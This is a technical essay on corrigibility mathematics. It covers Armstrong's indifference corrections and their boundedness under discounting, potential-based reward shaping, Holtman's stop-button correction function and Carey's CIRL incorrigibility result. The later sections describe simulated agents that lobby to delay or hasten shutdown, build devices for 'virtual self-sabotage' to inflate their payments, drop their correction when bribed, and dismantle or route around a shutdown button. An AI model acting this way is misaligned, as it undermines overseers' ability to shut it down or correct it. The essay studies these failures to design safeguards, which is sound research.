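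All these terms are positive, so nothing offsets their growth. In Armstrong's recursion, however, each link in a chain of corrections reverses the sign, so chains with odd and even numbers of links can cancel each other. The bound on D doesn't account for this cancellation, because it replaces every term with its absolute value. It would be the same if the recursion added later D's instead of subtracting them. The bound therefore proves that a discount factor below one half is sufficient for bounded corrections, but not that it is necessary.

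## Exact solutions: when the one-half limit matters and when it does not

Solving the recursion exactly takes account of the signs, which the bound ignored. Armstrong published no solution for an endless series of changes, so the formulas for D and the numerical examples below are not from his posts, except for the results that carry his name.

### One total in place of many corrections

Write Sₜ for the discounted sum of the present correction and all later ones:

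Sₜ = Dₜ + γDₜ₊₁ + γ²Dₜ₊₂ + …

Armstrong sets Dₜ equal to the gap bₜ minus the later corrections that the agent expects. Moving those corrections to the left-hand side gives

Eₜ[Sₜ] = bₜ.

At every step, then, the agent expects its corrections from that point on to add up to the present gap. Everything in Sₜ after the first term is γSₜ₊₁, so

Dₜ = bₜ − γEₜ[Sₜ₊₁].

Tomorrow's estimator will expect Sₜ₊₁ to equal bₜ₊₁. Suppose that today's estimator gets the same figure whether it forecasts Sₜ₊₁ directly or forecasts what tomorrow's estimator will expect. Then Eₜ[Sₜ₊₁] equals Eₜ[bₜ₊₁], and the endless series shrinks to a single term:

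Dₜ = bₜ − γEₜ[bₜ₊₁].

For every γ below 1, if the gap never exceeds B in size, D never exceeds (1+γ)B. At γ = 0.9 the worst-case gap is 200, so no correction can exceed 380. This is large compared with a maximum reward of 10, but the contraction argument gave no limit at this discount factor.

Substituting the formula back into the recursion confirms that it works. The corrections add up to

(bₜ − γbₜ₊₁) + (γbₜ₊₁ − γ²bₜ₊₂) + (γ²bₜ₊₂ − γ³bₜ₊₃) + …

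and this sum telescopes: each term cancels part of the next, leaving bₜ and a remainder that discounting shrinks to zero.

If the gap b is 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, the formula gives D = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The total weight of all present and future steps is 10, so payments of 0.1 add up to 1, as they should. Repeated substitution would never find this answer. Starting from a guess of 0, Armstrong's rule returns 1, then −8, then 73, and each error is nine times as large as the last.

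### What the estimators have to agree about

In *Double indifference is better indifference*, Armstrong calls estimators sequentially unbiased if today's expectation of a later estimate always equals today's estimate. An agent that starts with one set of probabilities and updates it by Bayes' rule has this property. It may expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction.

In the coin toss, suppose a sensor reading will move the agent's probability of heads from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The compensatory reward C is 2q − 1 for a probability q, so it will be either 0.8 or −0.8. Its average is zero, the same as under the present estimator, so the agent gains nothing in expectation by taking the reading, and the gap b is zero. The swap to the sure-of-heads estimator is different because the agent knows beforehand that its probability will rise to 1.

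Armstrong proves that D is always zero for such estimators, leaving aside questions of convergence. This result is stronger than boundedness. He begins with an agent that faces one change of goal and has one chance to change its estimator beforehand. There is no later D to subtract, so D is the difference between the C that the old estimator would set and the C that it expects the new one to set. Sequential unbiasedness makes those two equal, so D is zero. If the agent also has an earlier chance to change its estimator, the later D to subtract is zero, so the earlier D is zero too. The same reasoning applies to every chance before that. Because the formulas are linear, he can extend the result to many changes of goal.

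The exact solution settles the open question of convergence. If b is zero at every step, then bₜ − γEₜ[bₜ₊₁] is also zero at any discount factor below 1, so such an agent needs only the original compensatory reward.

Armstrong also notes a resemblance to the conditions for learning values successfully in the cake-or-death problem. In that problem, the agent avoided asking its programmers because it could predict which way their answer would move its estimate.

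An agent needs D only if its estimators are biased, and the bounded formula can still apply in that case because it only requires the estimators to give the same value for the total of the later corrections. In the detour from the coin-toss example, the agent gives up a sharper estimator at step 0 and takes it back at step 1. The two estimators make different predictions about the toss, but both predict the payment of 0.2. The gap is 0 at the first step and 0.2 at the second, and there is no discounting, so the formula gives D = 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 at step 0. Armstrong's recursion gives the same figure.

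They foresee it because Armstrong lets each estimator know exactly what the other will calculate. In the comments on *Example of double indifference*, a reader asks whether a third layer of payments might be needed when one estimator misjudges another's output. Armstrong answers that he does not assume such accurate forecasts in general, and that with them "everything becomes much simpler". It is therefore an open question whether a limited agent could forecast its own future payments this well, and the size of D depends on the answer.

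### Why the chains of corrections cancel

The chains counted in the proof also explain the cancellation. A gap k steps ahead affects the present correction through 2ᵏ⁻¹ chains of D's, which differ in their intermediate stops. Each chain has a discount weight of γᵏ, and each link reverses the sign.

For a gap three steps ahead, the direct chain has one link and counts negatively. The two chains with one stop count positively, and the one chain with two stops counts negatively, so the total is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. For a gap ten steps ahead, there are 512 chains, half positive and half negative.

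At every distance of two steps or more, the chains cancel in pairs. Each chain that stops at the next step is paired with the chain that skips that step but is otherwise identical. The first has one more link, so the two have opposite signs. At a distance of one step, there is no step in between to skip, so the only chain has no partner and supplies the term −γEₜ[bₜ₊₁] in the exact solution.

The pairing also explains why agreement matters. The chain that stops at the next step goes through tomorrow's estimator, so it contributes today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation. The other chain contributes today's expectation directly. If these two contributions differ in size, they do not fully cancel.

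If nothing cancelled, the gap k steps ahead would have a weight of 2ᵏ⁻¹γᵏ, or half of (2γ)ᵏ. For a gap ten steps ahead, the weight is about 0.05 at γ = 0.4, 3.1 at γ = 0.6 and 179 at γ = 0.9.

### An estimator that always expects the opposite

We can build an estimator for which nothing cancels. Suppose that each observation is either +1 or −1, and that the agent always expects every later observation to be the opposite of the last one it saw. After a +1, it is certain that only −1s will follow, and if another +1 arrives, it is just as certain that the −1s will start with the next observation. Suppose also that the gap bₜ equals the last observation.

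Suppose the process ends after a fixed number of steps. After a final observation of +1 there are no later corrections, so D is 1. One step earlier, an agent that has just seen +1 expects −1 next, so it expects the next D to be −1. Subtracting γ times −1 raises its present correction to 1 + γ. The present correction grows because it has to offset later corrections, which this agent always expects to have the opposite sign from the present one.

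Now let every observation turn out to be +1. At each step, the agent expects the exact mirror image of the corrections it will in fact receive, so Dₜ = 1 + γSₜ₊₁. Adding γSₜ₊₁ for the later corrections gives

Sₜ = 1 + 2γSₜ₊₁.

The factor 2γ is the one from the chain count, and here it applies in full.

| γ | D with 10 steps to go | D with 20 steps to go | Total S over those 10 further steps, if all observations are +1 |
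|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 16.6 | 113 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 402 | about 143,000 | 802 |

At γ = 0.4 the total never rises above 5, however many steps remain, but at γ = 0.9 it almost doubles with every extra step. The agent does not expect this growth. With ten steps to go, it receives a correction of about 402 and expects later corrections to cancel about 401 of it, leaving the gap of 1. On the all-plus path, the later corrections add another 401 instead.

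Without a last step, one bounded solution at γ = 0.9 is a correction of −0.125 after every +1 and 0.125 after every −1. An agent that has just seen +1 expects to receive 0.125 at every later step, which has a discounted value of 9 × 0.125 = 1.125. Adding the present −0.125 gives 1, as the recursion requires. There are infinitely many other bounded solutions. For example, the first correction could be 0.5, followed on the all-plus path by 0.22 and then by values that approach −0.125. At γ = 0.5 exactly, there is no bounded solution.

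Such solutions seem a poor basis for a design because each payment depends on promises of later ones, with no final payment to fix their size. If the process has a last step, even a very distant one, working backward from it produces the exploding figures in the table.

The example therefore shows that the one-half limit can be real, at least for payments calculated backward from an end point. But it is close to a worst case, because the agent knows that its next observation will reverse all its forecasts and learns nothing from a long run of failures. The gap is also assumed, not produced by an actual change of goal.

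### How much disagreement is too much

Most estimators should fall somewhere between perfect agreement and perfect opposition. To measure where, let N be the largest absolute value of any expectation that the agent's estimators ever have of a later total S. Let εN be the largest difference between an estimator's own expectation of such a total and its expectation of what a later estimator will expect. Sequentially unbiased estimators have ε = 0. Both expectations lie between −N and N, so ε is at most 2, and the estimator that always expects the opposite reaches this maximum.

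Consider a forecast, made at some earlier step, of the total Sₜ = Dₜ + γSₜ₊₁. By step t the agent will know Dₜ, so the two estimators can disagree only about the second part. Their disagreement is therefore at most γεN. The estimator at step t expects the whole total to be bₜ, which is at most B in size, and so

N ≤ B + εγN.

If εγ is below 1, this gives N ≤ B/(1−εγ). Each D is bₜ minus γ times an expectation no larger than N, so D is no larger than B + γB/(1−εγ).

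The argument gives the same bound for any finite number of steps. For an infinite process, if the measure ε also applies to changes in these totals, moving the end point one step further away changes the present correction by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as the powers of εγ, so the corrections converge to a bounded solution.

Setting ε = 0 recovers the exact solution's limit of (1+γ)B, and setting ε = 2 recovers the general bound and its condition that γ be below one half. The table gives the limit on D as a multiple of B:

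| ε | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 3.0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Any ε up to 1 is compatible with every discount factor below 1. If an agent expects a total of 5 and expects tomorrow's estimator to put it at 5.5, its ε on that forecast is at most about 0.09. If all its forecasts were this close, moving from γ = 0.4 to γ = 0.99 would raise the multiple only from 1.4 to 2.1. B would still grow because more future compensation is at stake, but the chain reaction between corrections would add very little.

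Disagreement between estimators should be measured against the agent's largest expectation, because measuring it against the largest possible outcome can make a dangerous estimator look harmless. Suppose that after each observation, the agent gives every later one only a 60% chance of being the opposite. After a +1, its expectation for the observation two steps ahead is −0.2, but it predicts that tomorrow's estimator will give +0.04 on average for the same observation. The difference of 0.24 is small compared with outcomes of size 1, but it is 1.2 times the largest expectation this agent ever has, which is 0.2. The same ratio holds for its forecasts of S, so ε is 1.2.

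At γ = 0.9, εγ is 1.08, so the corrections grow. If the gap is again the last observation, D is about 3.6 with ten steps to go and 104 with fifty. With a 55% chance instead of 60%, ε falls to 1.1 and εγ to 0.99, and D levels off at 10. In this family of estimators, the corrections stay bounded exactly when εγ is below 1, so no general argument could guarantee bounded corrections under a weaker condition.

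A small bias therefore does not guarantee bounded payments. It helps if the agent's forecasts of its own payments stay mostly unchanged after the next update. An agent with a small bias that reverses with each new observation does not meet this condition.

### The same recursion with only positive terms

The altruism model from economics is a relative of this recursion in which the signs offer no help. With a slope of 1, and with u for the satisfaction a generation gets from its own consumption, its total welfare is

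Uₜ = uₜ + αUₜ₊₁ + α²Uₜ₊₂ + …

Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, a paper that draws on their work from 1968, solve a slightly more general version by reducing it to a one-step recursion. The method is to subtract α times the next generation's equation from the present one. Nearly all of the sum disappears, and what remains is

Uₜ = uₜ − αuₜ₊₁ + 2αUₜ₊₁.

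One α comes from the grandmother's direct concern for her son's welfare. The other stands in for all her concern about later generations, which is proportional to his own concern for them. When the forecasts agree, the same substitution in Armstrong's recursion gives the coefficients γ and −γ, which sum to zero, so the next correction drops out of the equation.

Fels and Zeckhauser think the weights on later generations' consumption should decline, which requires the coefficient 2α to be below 1. Their general model also includes a weight d on all later welfare together and a weight b on the generation's own total welfare. The condition then becomes α < (1−b)/(1−b+d). This limit on α is one half when b = 0 and d = 1, and it rises to 0.8 if concern for descendants weakens to d = 0.25 with b still 0. Galperti and Strulovici reach the same figure in a different way, since their limit on the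 slope of concern, (1−α)/α, equals 0.25 at α = 0.8.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, study how a person's concern for their own future welfare determines the weights they place on future consumption. They prove by induction that welfare weights of αᵗ produce consumption weights of half of (2α)ᵗ, which matches the chain count. At α = 0.5, every future period counts half as much as the present, so the weights have an infinite sum over an endless future. Sáez-Martí and Weibull note that this case is biologically interesting because the genetic relatedness of parent and child is also one half.

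In their other cases, the limit on α depends on how many future periods' welfare people care about directly. If people care directly only about their welfare in the next period, the weight on consumption t periods ahead is αᵗ, and the total stays finite for any α below 1, as in the Bellman equation. If they care directly about the next two periods, the number of chains follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). The ratio of successive terms approaches 1.618, so the total stays finite for α below about 0.618. With three periods the limit is about 0.544, and it approaches one half as the number of periods grows.

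They also apply their formula to an estimate of how American households discount consumption. It implies that the households give welfare t years ahead a weight of about 1.22 × 0.43ᵗ. With a multiplier of 1.22, the condition in Fels and Zeckhauser's model requires the base, here 0.43, to be below 0.45, so the households narrowly satisfy it.

Other difficulties disappear when each generation cares directly about only the next one. Galperti and Strulovici prove that successive generations with the same purely altruistic preferences will agree on long-term plans only if each cares directly about just the next one. *Nonpaternalistic intergenerational altruism* (1987) shows that a stable savings policy exists however many later generations each one cares about directly. Some such policies are wasteful, meaning that consumption could have been higher at every date. This waste can occur only if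 generations care directly about more than the next one.

When α is above one half, the altruism equation still has bounded solutions, but they make no economic sense. If every generation's consumption is worth 1 and α is 0.6, then U = −2 satisfies the equation, because later generations contribute 1.5 × (−2) = −3. Doubling everyone's consumption would lower welfare to −4. The general solution also contains a free constant, which Fels and Zeckhauser set to zero because it has no connection with consumption. At α = 0.6, a nonzero constant allows successive generations of a family that consumes nothing to have welfare of 1, 0.83, 0.69 and so on, each content only because its descendants are. These solutions resemble the self-supporting payments in the opposite-expecting example. An economist can discard them by requiring that welfare rise with consumption, but there is no comparable rule for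 the direction of a corrective payment.

*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) treats such systems more generally, using matrices with a dominant diagonal. In the simplest definition, the diagonal entry in each row is larger than all the other entries in the row combined, ignoring signs. The altruism model's matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −α, −α², −α³ and so on beside it. Ignoring signs, the off-diagonal entries in a row add up to α/(1−α), which is less than 1 only if α is below one half.

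Armstrong's recursion has a matrix whose entries are the same size as the altruism model's but opposite in sign, so the test gives the same limit of one half. That limit is correct for the altruism model but can be far too strict for corrections.

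## Proofs and simulations of schemes whose corrections cancel

Some payment schemes avoid the one-half limit because most of each payment cancels against the next. Armstrong observed in 2016 that the compensatory reward C already does this. Suppose the warehouse robot moves from sorting to sweeping, then to charging batteries, and that its utility functions score whole histories. It expects 8 from sorting, 3 from sweeping and 6 from charging. The first payment is 8 − 3 = 5 and the second is 3 − 6 = −3, so the total is 2, which is the value of sorting minus the value of charging. With a hundred changes, the value of every goal in the middle would still be added once and subtracted once. Bounds on the first and last goals therefore bound the expected total without a discount factor.

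With discounted rewards, the robot also earns rewards between the changes. If γ is 0.9 and it sweeps for two steps at 0.3 per step, it earns 0.57, and the delay shrinks the second payment to −2.43. The payments now total 2.57, which equals the 8 from sorting, minus the 0.57 from sweeping, minus the 4.86 that charging is worth from two steps away. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) in absolute value, however often the goal changes. At γ = 0.9 that limit is 10, compared with the 100 allowed for in the proof of the one-half limit.

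The corrections cancel only if the robot values sweeping consistently. Suppose that, in the first version of the example, the robot switches while sweeping to a new estimator that values sweeping at 9. The second payment becomes 9 − 6 = 3, and the total rises from 2 to 8. An agent that can choose its estimator could create such discrepancies on purpose to raise its total, and D exists to remove this incentive.

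### Potential-based reward shaping

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add bonuses to guide a learner that would otherwise wait a long time for its first reward. A badly chosen bonus changes which behavior is best. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at its goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, one step forward and one step back earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a learner with a similar bonus rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

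The slides explain a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation s, and pay the learner

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step back now costs 3, so the round trip earns −2.

To see why this works in general, add up the payments over T steps:

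[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The corrections add each intermediate state's potential on arrival and subtract it with the same weight on departure, so their discounted sum over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The corrections then change every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). This preserves the gaps between policies, so the best policy stays best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

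A three-step task at γ = 0.9 shows the cancellation:

| Move | Φ before | Φ after | Payment | Discounted payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 5 | 4 | −1.4 | −1.26 |
| Third, to the end | 4 | 0 | −4 | −3.24 |

The total is −2, which is the starting potential with its sign reversed. Any other route between the same start and end gives the same total.

If the final situation had a potential of 10 instead of 0, the total would be 5.29, and the learner would have a reason to finish there even if the task gave it none. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) identifies this leftover potential as a source of bias whenever a learning algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every final situation. Discounting makes the leftover small only if the end is far enough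 away. After 50 steps, a final potential of 10 adds about 0.05 to the total at γ = 0.9 but about 6 at γ = 0.99.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added payment, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has to use payments that cancel in this way.

The exact solution for D, bₜ − γEₜ[bₜ₊₁], has the same form with −b as the potential. D can still influence the agent because b depends on the estimator the agent has just chosen. A potential that depends only on the situation would add the same amount to every choice.

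Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value function, because the learner would then have almost nothing left to learn. Designers have to estimate it, and they may revise the estimate during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows such revisions. The added rewards still telescope if each situation has the same potential when the learner arrives as when it leaves.

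A learner that controlled the estimate could gain reward by breaking this rule. If it enters a situation with a potential of 5 and lowers the potential to 1 before leaving, then at γ = 0.9 it receives 4.5 on arrival and gives back only 0.9, after discounting, on departure. Bahrpeyma warns that when a potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged problem that includes those estimates and does not carry over to the original task.

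### Holtman's correction function

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses cancellation to make an agent neutral about a stop button. The agent has a normal reward function N until people press the button, and a different one, S, afterward. When they press it, the agent also receives

f = V(N) − V(S).

V is the value of each goal from that point on. This is the compensatory reward C, except that the first term here describes a future without any button, whereas Armstrong imagined a signal that fails at random.

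The proof works backward from the press, when the payment raises the agent's expected total from V(S) to V(N). One step earlier, the standard value recursion gives the present reward plus γ times the value of the next step. That next step is worth V(N) whether or not the press comes, so the agent chooses as if only N existed. The same substitution applies at every earlier step.

Holtman tested the function in a simulated car factory with a lifetime of 25 steps and a discount factor of 0.9. A petrol car earns 2 before people press the button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it does not lobby, they press it at the end of step 6. The agent predicts all of this perfectly.

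Without the correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. When one lobbying action could delay the press by five steps, it lobbied every fifth step and the press never came. With the correction, it built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on, at every level of lobbying power from 0.2 to 5 steps per action. At the press, the remaining 19 steps are worth about 173 under N and 86.5 under S, so f is 86.5. The whole run is then worth about 186 no matter when the press comes, so lobbying gains the agent nothing and loses it a car.

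Fixed rewards were as fragile here as the flat bonus was for the warehouse robot. The agent did not lobby when electric cars earned exactly 2 after the button press, but it lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5. The simulator also reproduced the coin-toss problem that Soares and colleagues had found in their own version of the payment. Agents with this type of payment accepted a gamble with a 30% chance of doubling one step's output and a 70% chance of losing it, after building an arm to press the button if they lost. Holtman's agent gambled only at even odds or better.

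The argument does not require γ to be below one half. Holtman allows any discount factor up to and including 1, although at 1 the values are finite only if the rewards eventually stop or die away. V(N) and V(S) are ordinary values that contain no corrections, so each obeys a Bellman equation. Holtman's design switches only once, from N to S, and for repeated changes he suggests an S that makes the agent accept authorized updates.

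Like the warehouse robot, the corrected agent plans as if its goal will never change. In one simulation, it gave up one step of production to improve the petrol line just before the button was pressed, and never used the improvement. In another, it would not give up a single car to stop a process that was going to disable electric production. Holtman fixed the second problem by adding a penalty of 10,000 to N whenever V(S) falls below a minimum. The agent then gave up production to stop the process. The penalty does not depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

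### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman's proof covers a large set of "non-hostile" universes that satisfy three conditions. The agent must always have a best action that leaves its reward function intact. Neither its reward calculations nor the physical world can depend on which reward function it has installed.

The first condition can fail if somebody offers the agent enough to give up its correction. In the simulation, a bribe of six petrol cars led the agent to replace f with zero and begin lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the bribe needed to 5,006 cars. But Holtman warns that a very large penalty could lead an agent to spend heavily on protection against unlikely accidents, or to give in to weak threats against its reward function.

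Holtman found a stranger failure while trying to complete the proof without the condition on the physical world. The agent can build a device that reads its reward function and wrecks electric-car production if that function is S alone. The device never acts in reality, because the agent keeps its full reward function, which combines N, S and f, even after the press. But the agent calculates V(S) by modeling a future in which it has only S installed, and the device does act in that future. If the device reduced V(S) from 86.5 to 20, the payment f would rise from 86.5 to 153. In the simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the larger payment sooner.

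Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. The repair is to calculate both terms for an agent that still has the full reward function installed but pursues only its N part or its S part. The device then finds the same reward function in the imagined futures as in the real one, so it can't lower V(S) alone. The repaired agent needs only a version of the first condition.

Designers could instead shield the agent's hardware so well that no device could read its reward function. Holtman points out that an agent with a mistaken model of physics might still believe in a detector that could never work, and that belief alone would increase the correction. This resembles the original coin toss, in which the agent gained from a false belief.

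Holtman's model gives the agent no way to tamper with its beliefs, so the repair does not settle the general problem of belief tampering. The reward function is part of the simulated world, where the agent can change it, but the predictor is outside that world. Holtman argues that the results extend to agents whose predictors learn, if those predictors are consistent enough, but learning from evidence gives an agent much less freedom than choosing what to believe. Holtman also expects an agent with an imperfect predictor to seek out and exploit the predictor's errors, and recommends penalizing plans whose outcomes are uncertain. The model also fixes the discount factor, so it does not cover an agent that could change its own γ.

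### Routes around the button

A correction to the agent's reward at the shutdown button may not influence what the agent does before it reaches the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a game in which an AI system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of the cases with an error, the system's preferred plan reduces people's payoff by 50, which lowers their average payoff across all cases by 2.5. They can gain at most 2 in any case, so they need a working shutdown button.

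Carey gives the system a simple indifference reward, equal to the reward it expects from continuing once it has reached the button. If avoiding the button slightly reduces the system's total reward, it goes to the button and people can shut it down. But if avoiding it slightly increases that total, for example because the system can reuse the hardware, the system goes around the button, and no set of instructions gives people a positive average result.

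For the warehouse robot, C might make the path past the button worth 8 with or without a shutdown, while dismantling the button for parts is worth 8.1. The payment makes the robot indifferent to shutdown on that path, but the robot never takes the path because dismantling the button is worth more. This problem arises at every discount factor, and Carey adds that a badly chosen discount rate can cause related problems.

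One reply is to raise the payment until shutdown is worth as much as the best way of avoiding it, here 8.1. Carey objects that the system is then indifferent, so its choice is often undefined. Breaking ties in favor of human instructions doesn't help much. The system would be indifferent wherever it could influence the chance of shutdown, so it would defer in all those cases and lose most of the autonomy that made it useful.

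Holtman's reply is to make avoidance difficult. In the factory, pressing or disabling the button multiplied one step's production by a factor that Holtman varied. The agent left the button alone at 0.99, was indifferent at 1.00, and pressed or disabled it at 1.01. Since a 1% difference in that step's production can change the agent's choice, Holtman wants a wide margin. In one design, the agent may keep pursuing N only while it receives signed messages from a control center, so disabling the button would require breaking the encryption or attacking the center. This seems workable when the designers can foresee the agent's options, but the agent may find easier ones that they missed.

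Giving the shutdown button strict priority over the agent's task avoids the need for an exact balance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an agent's goals so that no gain in the task can outweigh a loss of access to the button, and proves that the agent preserves this access in a one-step setting. Gaining an extra 0.1 in the task from the button's parts would no longer matter. But the agent judges access by the predicted probability that a shutdown will succeed, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

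Carey prefers a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify. The module would override the rest of the system even if the system's reward function or beliefs were wrong. The system would also need a small incentive to keep the module, and Carey leaves open how to provide one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead proposes changing the goal itself, in a way that also suits agents without a model of their world.

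### Payments that other participants cannot shift

Economists face a similar difficulty in mechanism design, the study of rules that give people with private information a reason to report it honestly. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, consider groups that make joint decisions over many periods. Each participant receives a payment equal to the change their latest report causes in everyone else's expected discounted payoffs, which gives them a reason to consider the others' interests. The others fund this payment so that the group needs no outside money, but they might then distort their own reports to owe less.

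The mechanism prevents this by paying for changes in a forecast. If the recipient is honest, the expected change is zero whatever the others have reported, because the errors in a sound forecast average to zero.

For example, suppose that Ann and Ben share a machine, and Ann is equally likely to have a high or a low need for it. Ben's expected payoff is 10 before she reports her need. If her need is high, it falls to 6 and she pays him 4. If her need is low, it rises to 14 and he pays her 4. By misreporting his own needs earlier, Ben could change these three figures to 8, 5 and 11, and the payments would then be 3 instead of 4. His expected payment from Ann is zero whether or not he lies, so he can't gain from her payments by lying.

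The incentives for honesty require "private values", meaning that one participant's information does not directly affect another's payoff. The balanced budget also requires independent types, meaning that one participant's private information does not directly affect the distribution of another's. Suppose Ben has private evidence that Ann's need is high with probability 0.8. Honest reporting then earns him an expected 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 from her payments, while the misreport earns 1.8. He now has a reason to exaggerate whatever makes the payments larger.

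The mechanism does not need strong discounting. Athey and Segal show that, under further conditions, participants can sustain it without outside enforcement if their discount factor is close enough to 1.

However, the mechanism's forecasts use probabilities that no participant can rewrite. If Ben could secretly set its probability of a high need to 0.2, its forecast of his payoff would start at 12.4. Ann would then pay him 6.4 if her need was high and receive only 1.6 if it was low. Ben still believes the two cases are equally likely, so he would expect to gain 2.4. An agent that calculates its own compensation with an estimator it can change could gain in the same way.

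## Finite horizons, rarer corrections and average reward as substitutes

Above γ = 0.5, D is sure to stay bounded only if the agent's successive estimators roughly agree about later payments. A designer who can't count on that agreement could instead change how the agent adds up its rewards. The agent could have a fixed lifetime, receive corrections less often, discount them separately, be stopped at a random time, or maximize its average reward. Any substitute must keep D bounded and keep the agent indifferent to changes of goal, without letting it gain from a distorted estimator.

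For a finite number of possible changes, Armstrong's *Double indifference is better indifference* states only that the sums converge. The figures for D below and those for the warehouse robot are new calculations from his recursion.

### A fixed lifetime

If a run ends after a known number of steps, its last correction has no later ones to offset, so it equals the gap b and can't exceed B, the largest possible gap. Without discounting, the correction before it can reach B + B = 2B, and the one before that B + 2B + B = 4B. The limit k steps before the last correction is 2ᵏB. B is also finite. With n rewards still to come, each between 0 and 1, the compensatory rewards can add up to at most n + (n−1) + … + 1, and the gap can be at most twice that sum. For twenty rewards, B is 420.

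Finite corrections can still be very large. The estimator that always predicts the opposite of its last observation reaches the limit, with a gap of 1. At γ = 1 with twenty steps remaining, the present correction is 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. If every observation is +1, the present and later corrections total 2²¹ − 1, or about 2.1 million.

Such payments are also very sensitive to the end date, since one extra step doubles the present correction. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) points out that designers often don't know a system's lifetime in advance, because how long they run it depends on how well it performs. Closer agreement between estimators removes this sensitivity. If their disagreement ε is 0.5, no correction exceeds 3B, however long the system runs.

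*Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same backward order to learning. The learner keeps a separate value estimate for each number of remaining steps. The zero-step estimate is exact, and each later estimate builds on the one before it. In this method, each extra step adds at most one more reward to a value, whereas an extra step can double a correction.

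A fixed lifetime passes the second test because each D still offsets every later payment the agent expects. It also keeps the agent's plans consistent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts it with a horizon of constant length that moves forward with the agent, which can make the agent abandon its plans.

### The seamless transition

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove their results for a run of fixed length n. One of their goals is a "seamless transition", in which the agent pursues u, including through long-term plans, until the switch, and then pursues v. They set the first term of C to the best value still attainable under u at the switch.

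At the door, their wristband robot also loses 1 if it asks a visitor for identification. Reward functions in this model score whole histories, so C includes any penalty from the door:

| What happened at the door | C | Reward for serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor has a wristband, no penalty | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visitor has no wristband, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans catch a wrong refusal and add a wristband | −2 | 1 | −1 |
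| Humans catch a wrong wristband and remove it | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the door penalties remain in the total. The robot's average penalty per visitor is 1/300 if it judges by looks, 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, and 1 if it asks everyone for identification. It therefore judges by looks, and it still serves everyone with a wristband at the bar.

In the proof, the expected value of v plus C before the switch is the value of v, plus the expected best value of u, minus the value that the agent expects to assign to v later. The two v terms cancel if the agent's estimates are sequentially unbiased, as they are when it knows the true model of its world. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows this model, which makes D unnecessary with or without discounting, so their theorem doesn't show whether a finite horizon keeps D bounded.

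The wristband example has little room for error. Giving everyone a wristband leaves 99.5% of visitors with one, compared with 50% when the robot judges by looks, and adds only 1/600 per visitor in penalties. If the estimator at the bar undervalued the reward for serving by more than about 0.34%, C would leave enough of that reward uncancelled to make wristbands for everyone the better policy again.

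The same figure limits a safeguard that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest. They warn that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting C, and propose subtracting slightly less than the full value under v to make C more stable. In this example, the amount subtracted must fall short of the full value by less than 0.34%.

They also describe a method that needs no payment. If the robot counts only the visitors whom humans check, all adults among them end up with wristbands whatever it did at the door. Its income from drinks therefore no longer depends on its door decisions, and judging by looks leads to fewer penalties than letting everyone in (one wrong decision in three instead of one in two). The method works only if the robot cannot influence who gets checked.

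### Planning a few steps ahead, indefinitely

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that acts forever but plans only N steps ahead. At each step, it chooses the best action in a "planning world" that ends after N steps, then takes that action in the real world.

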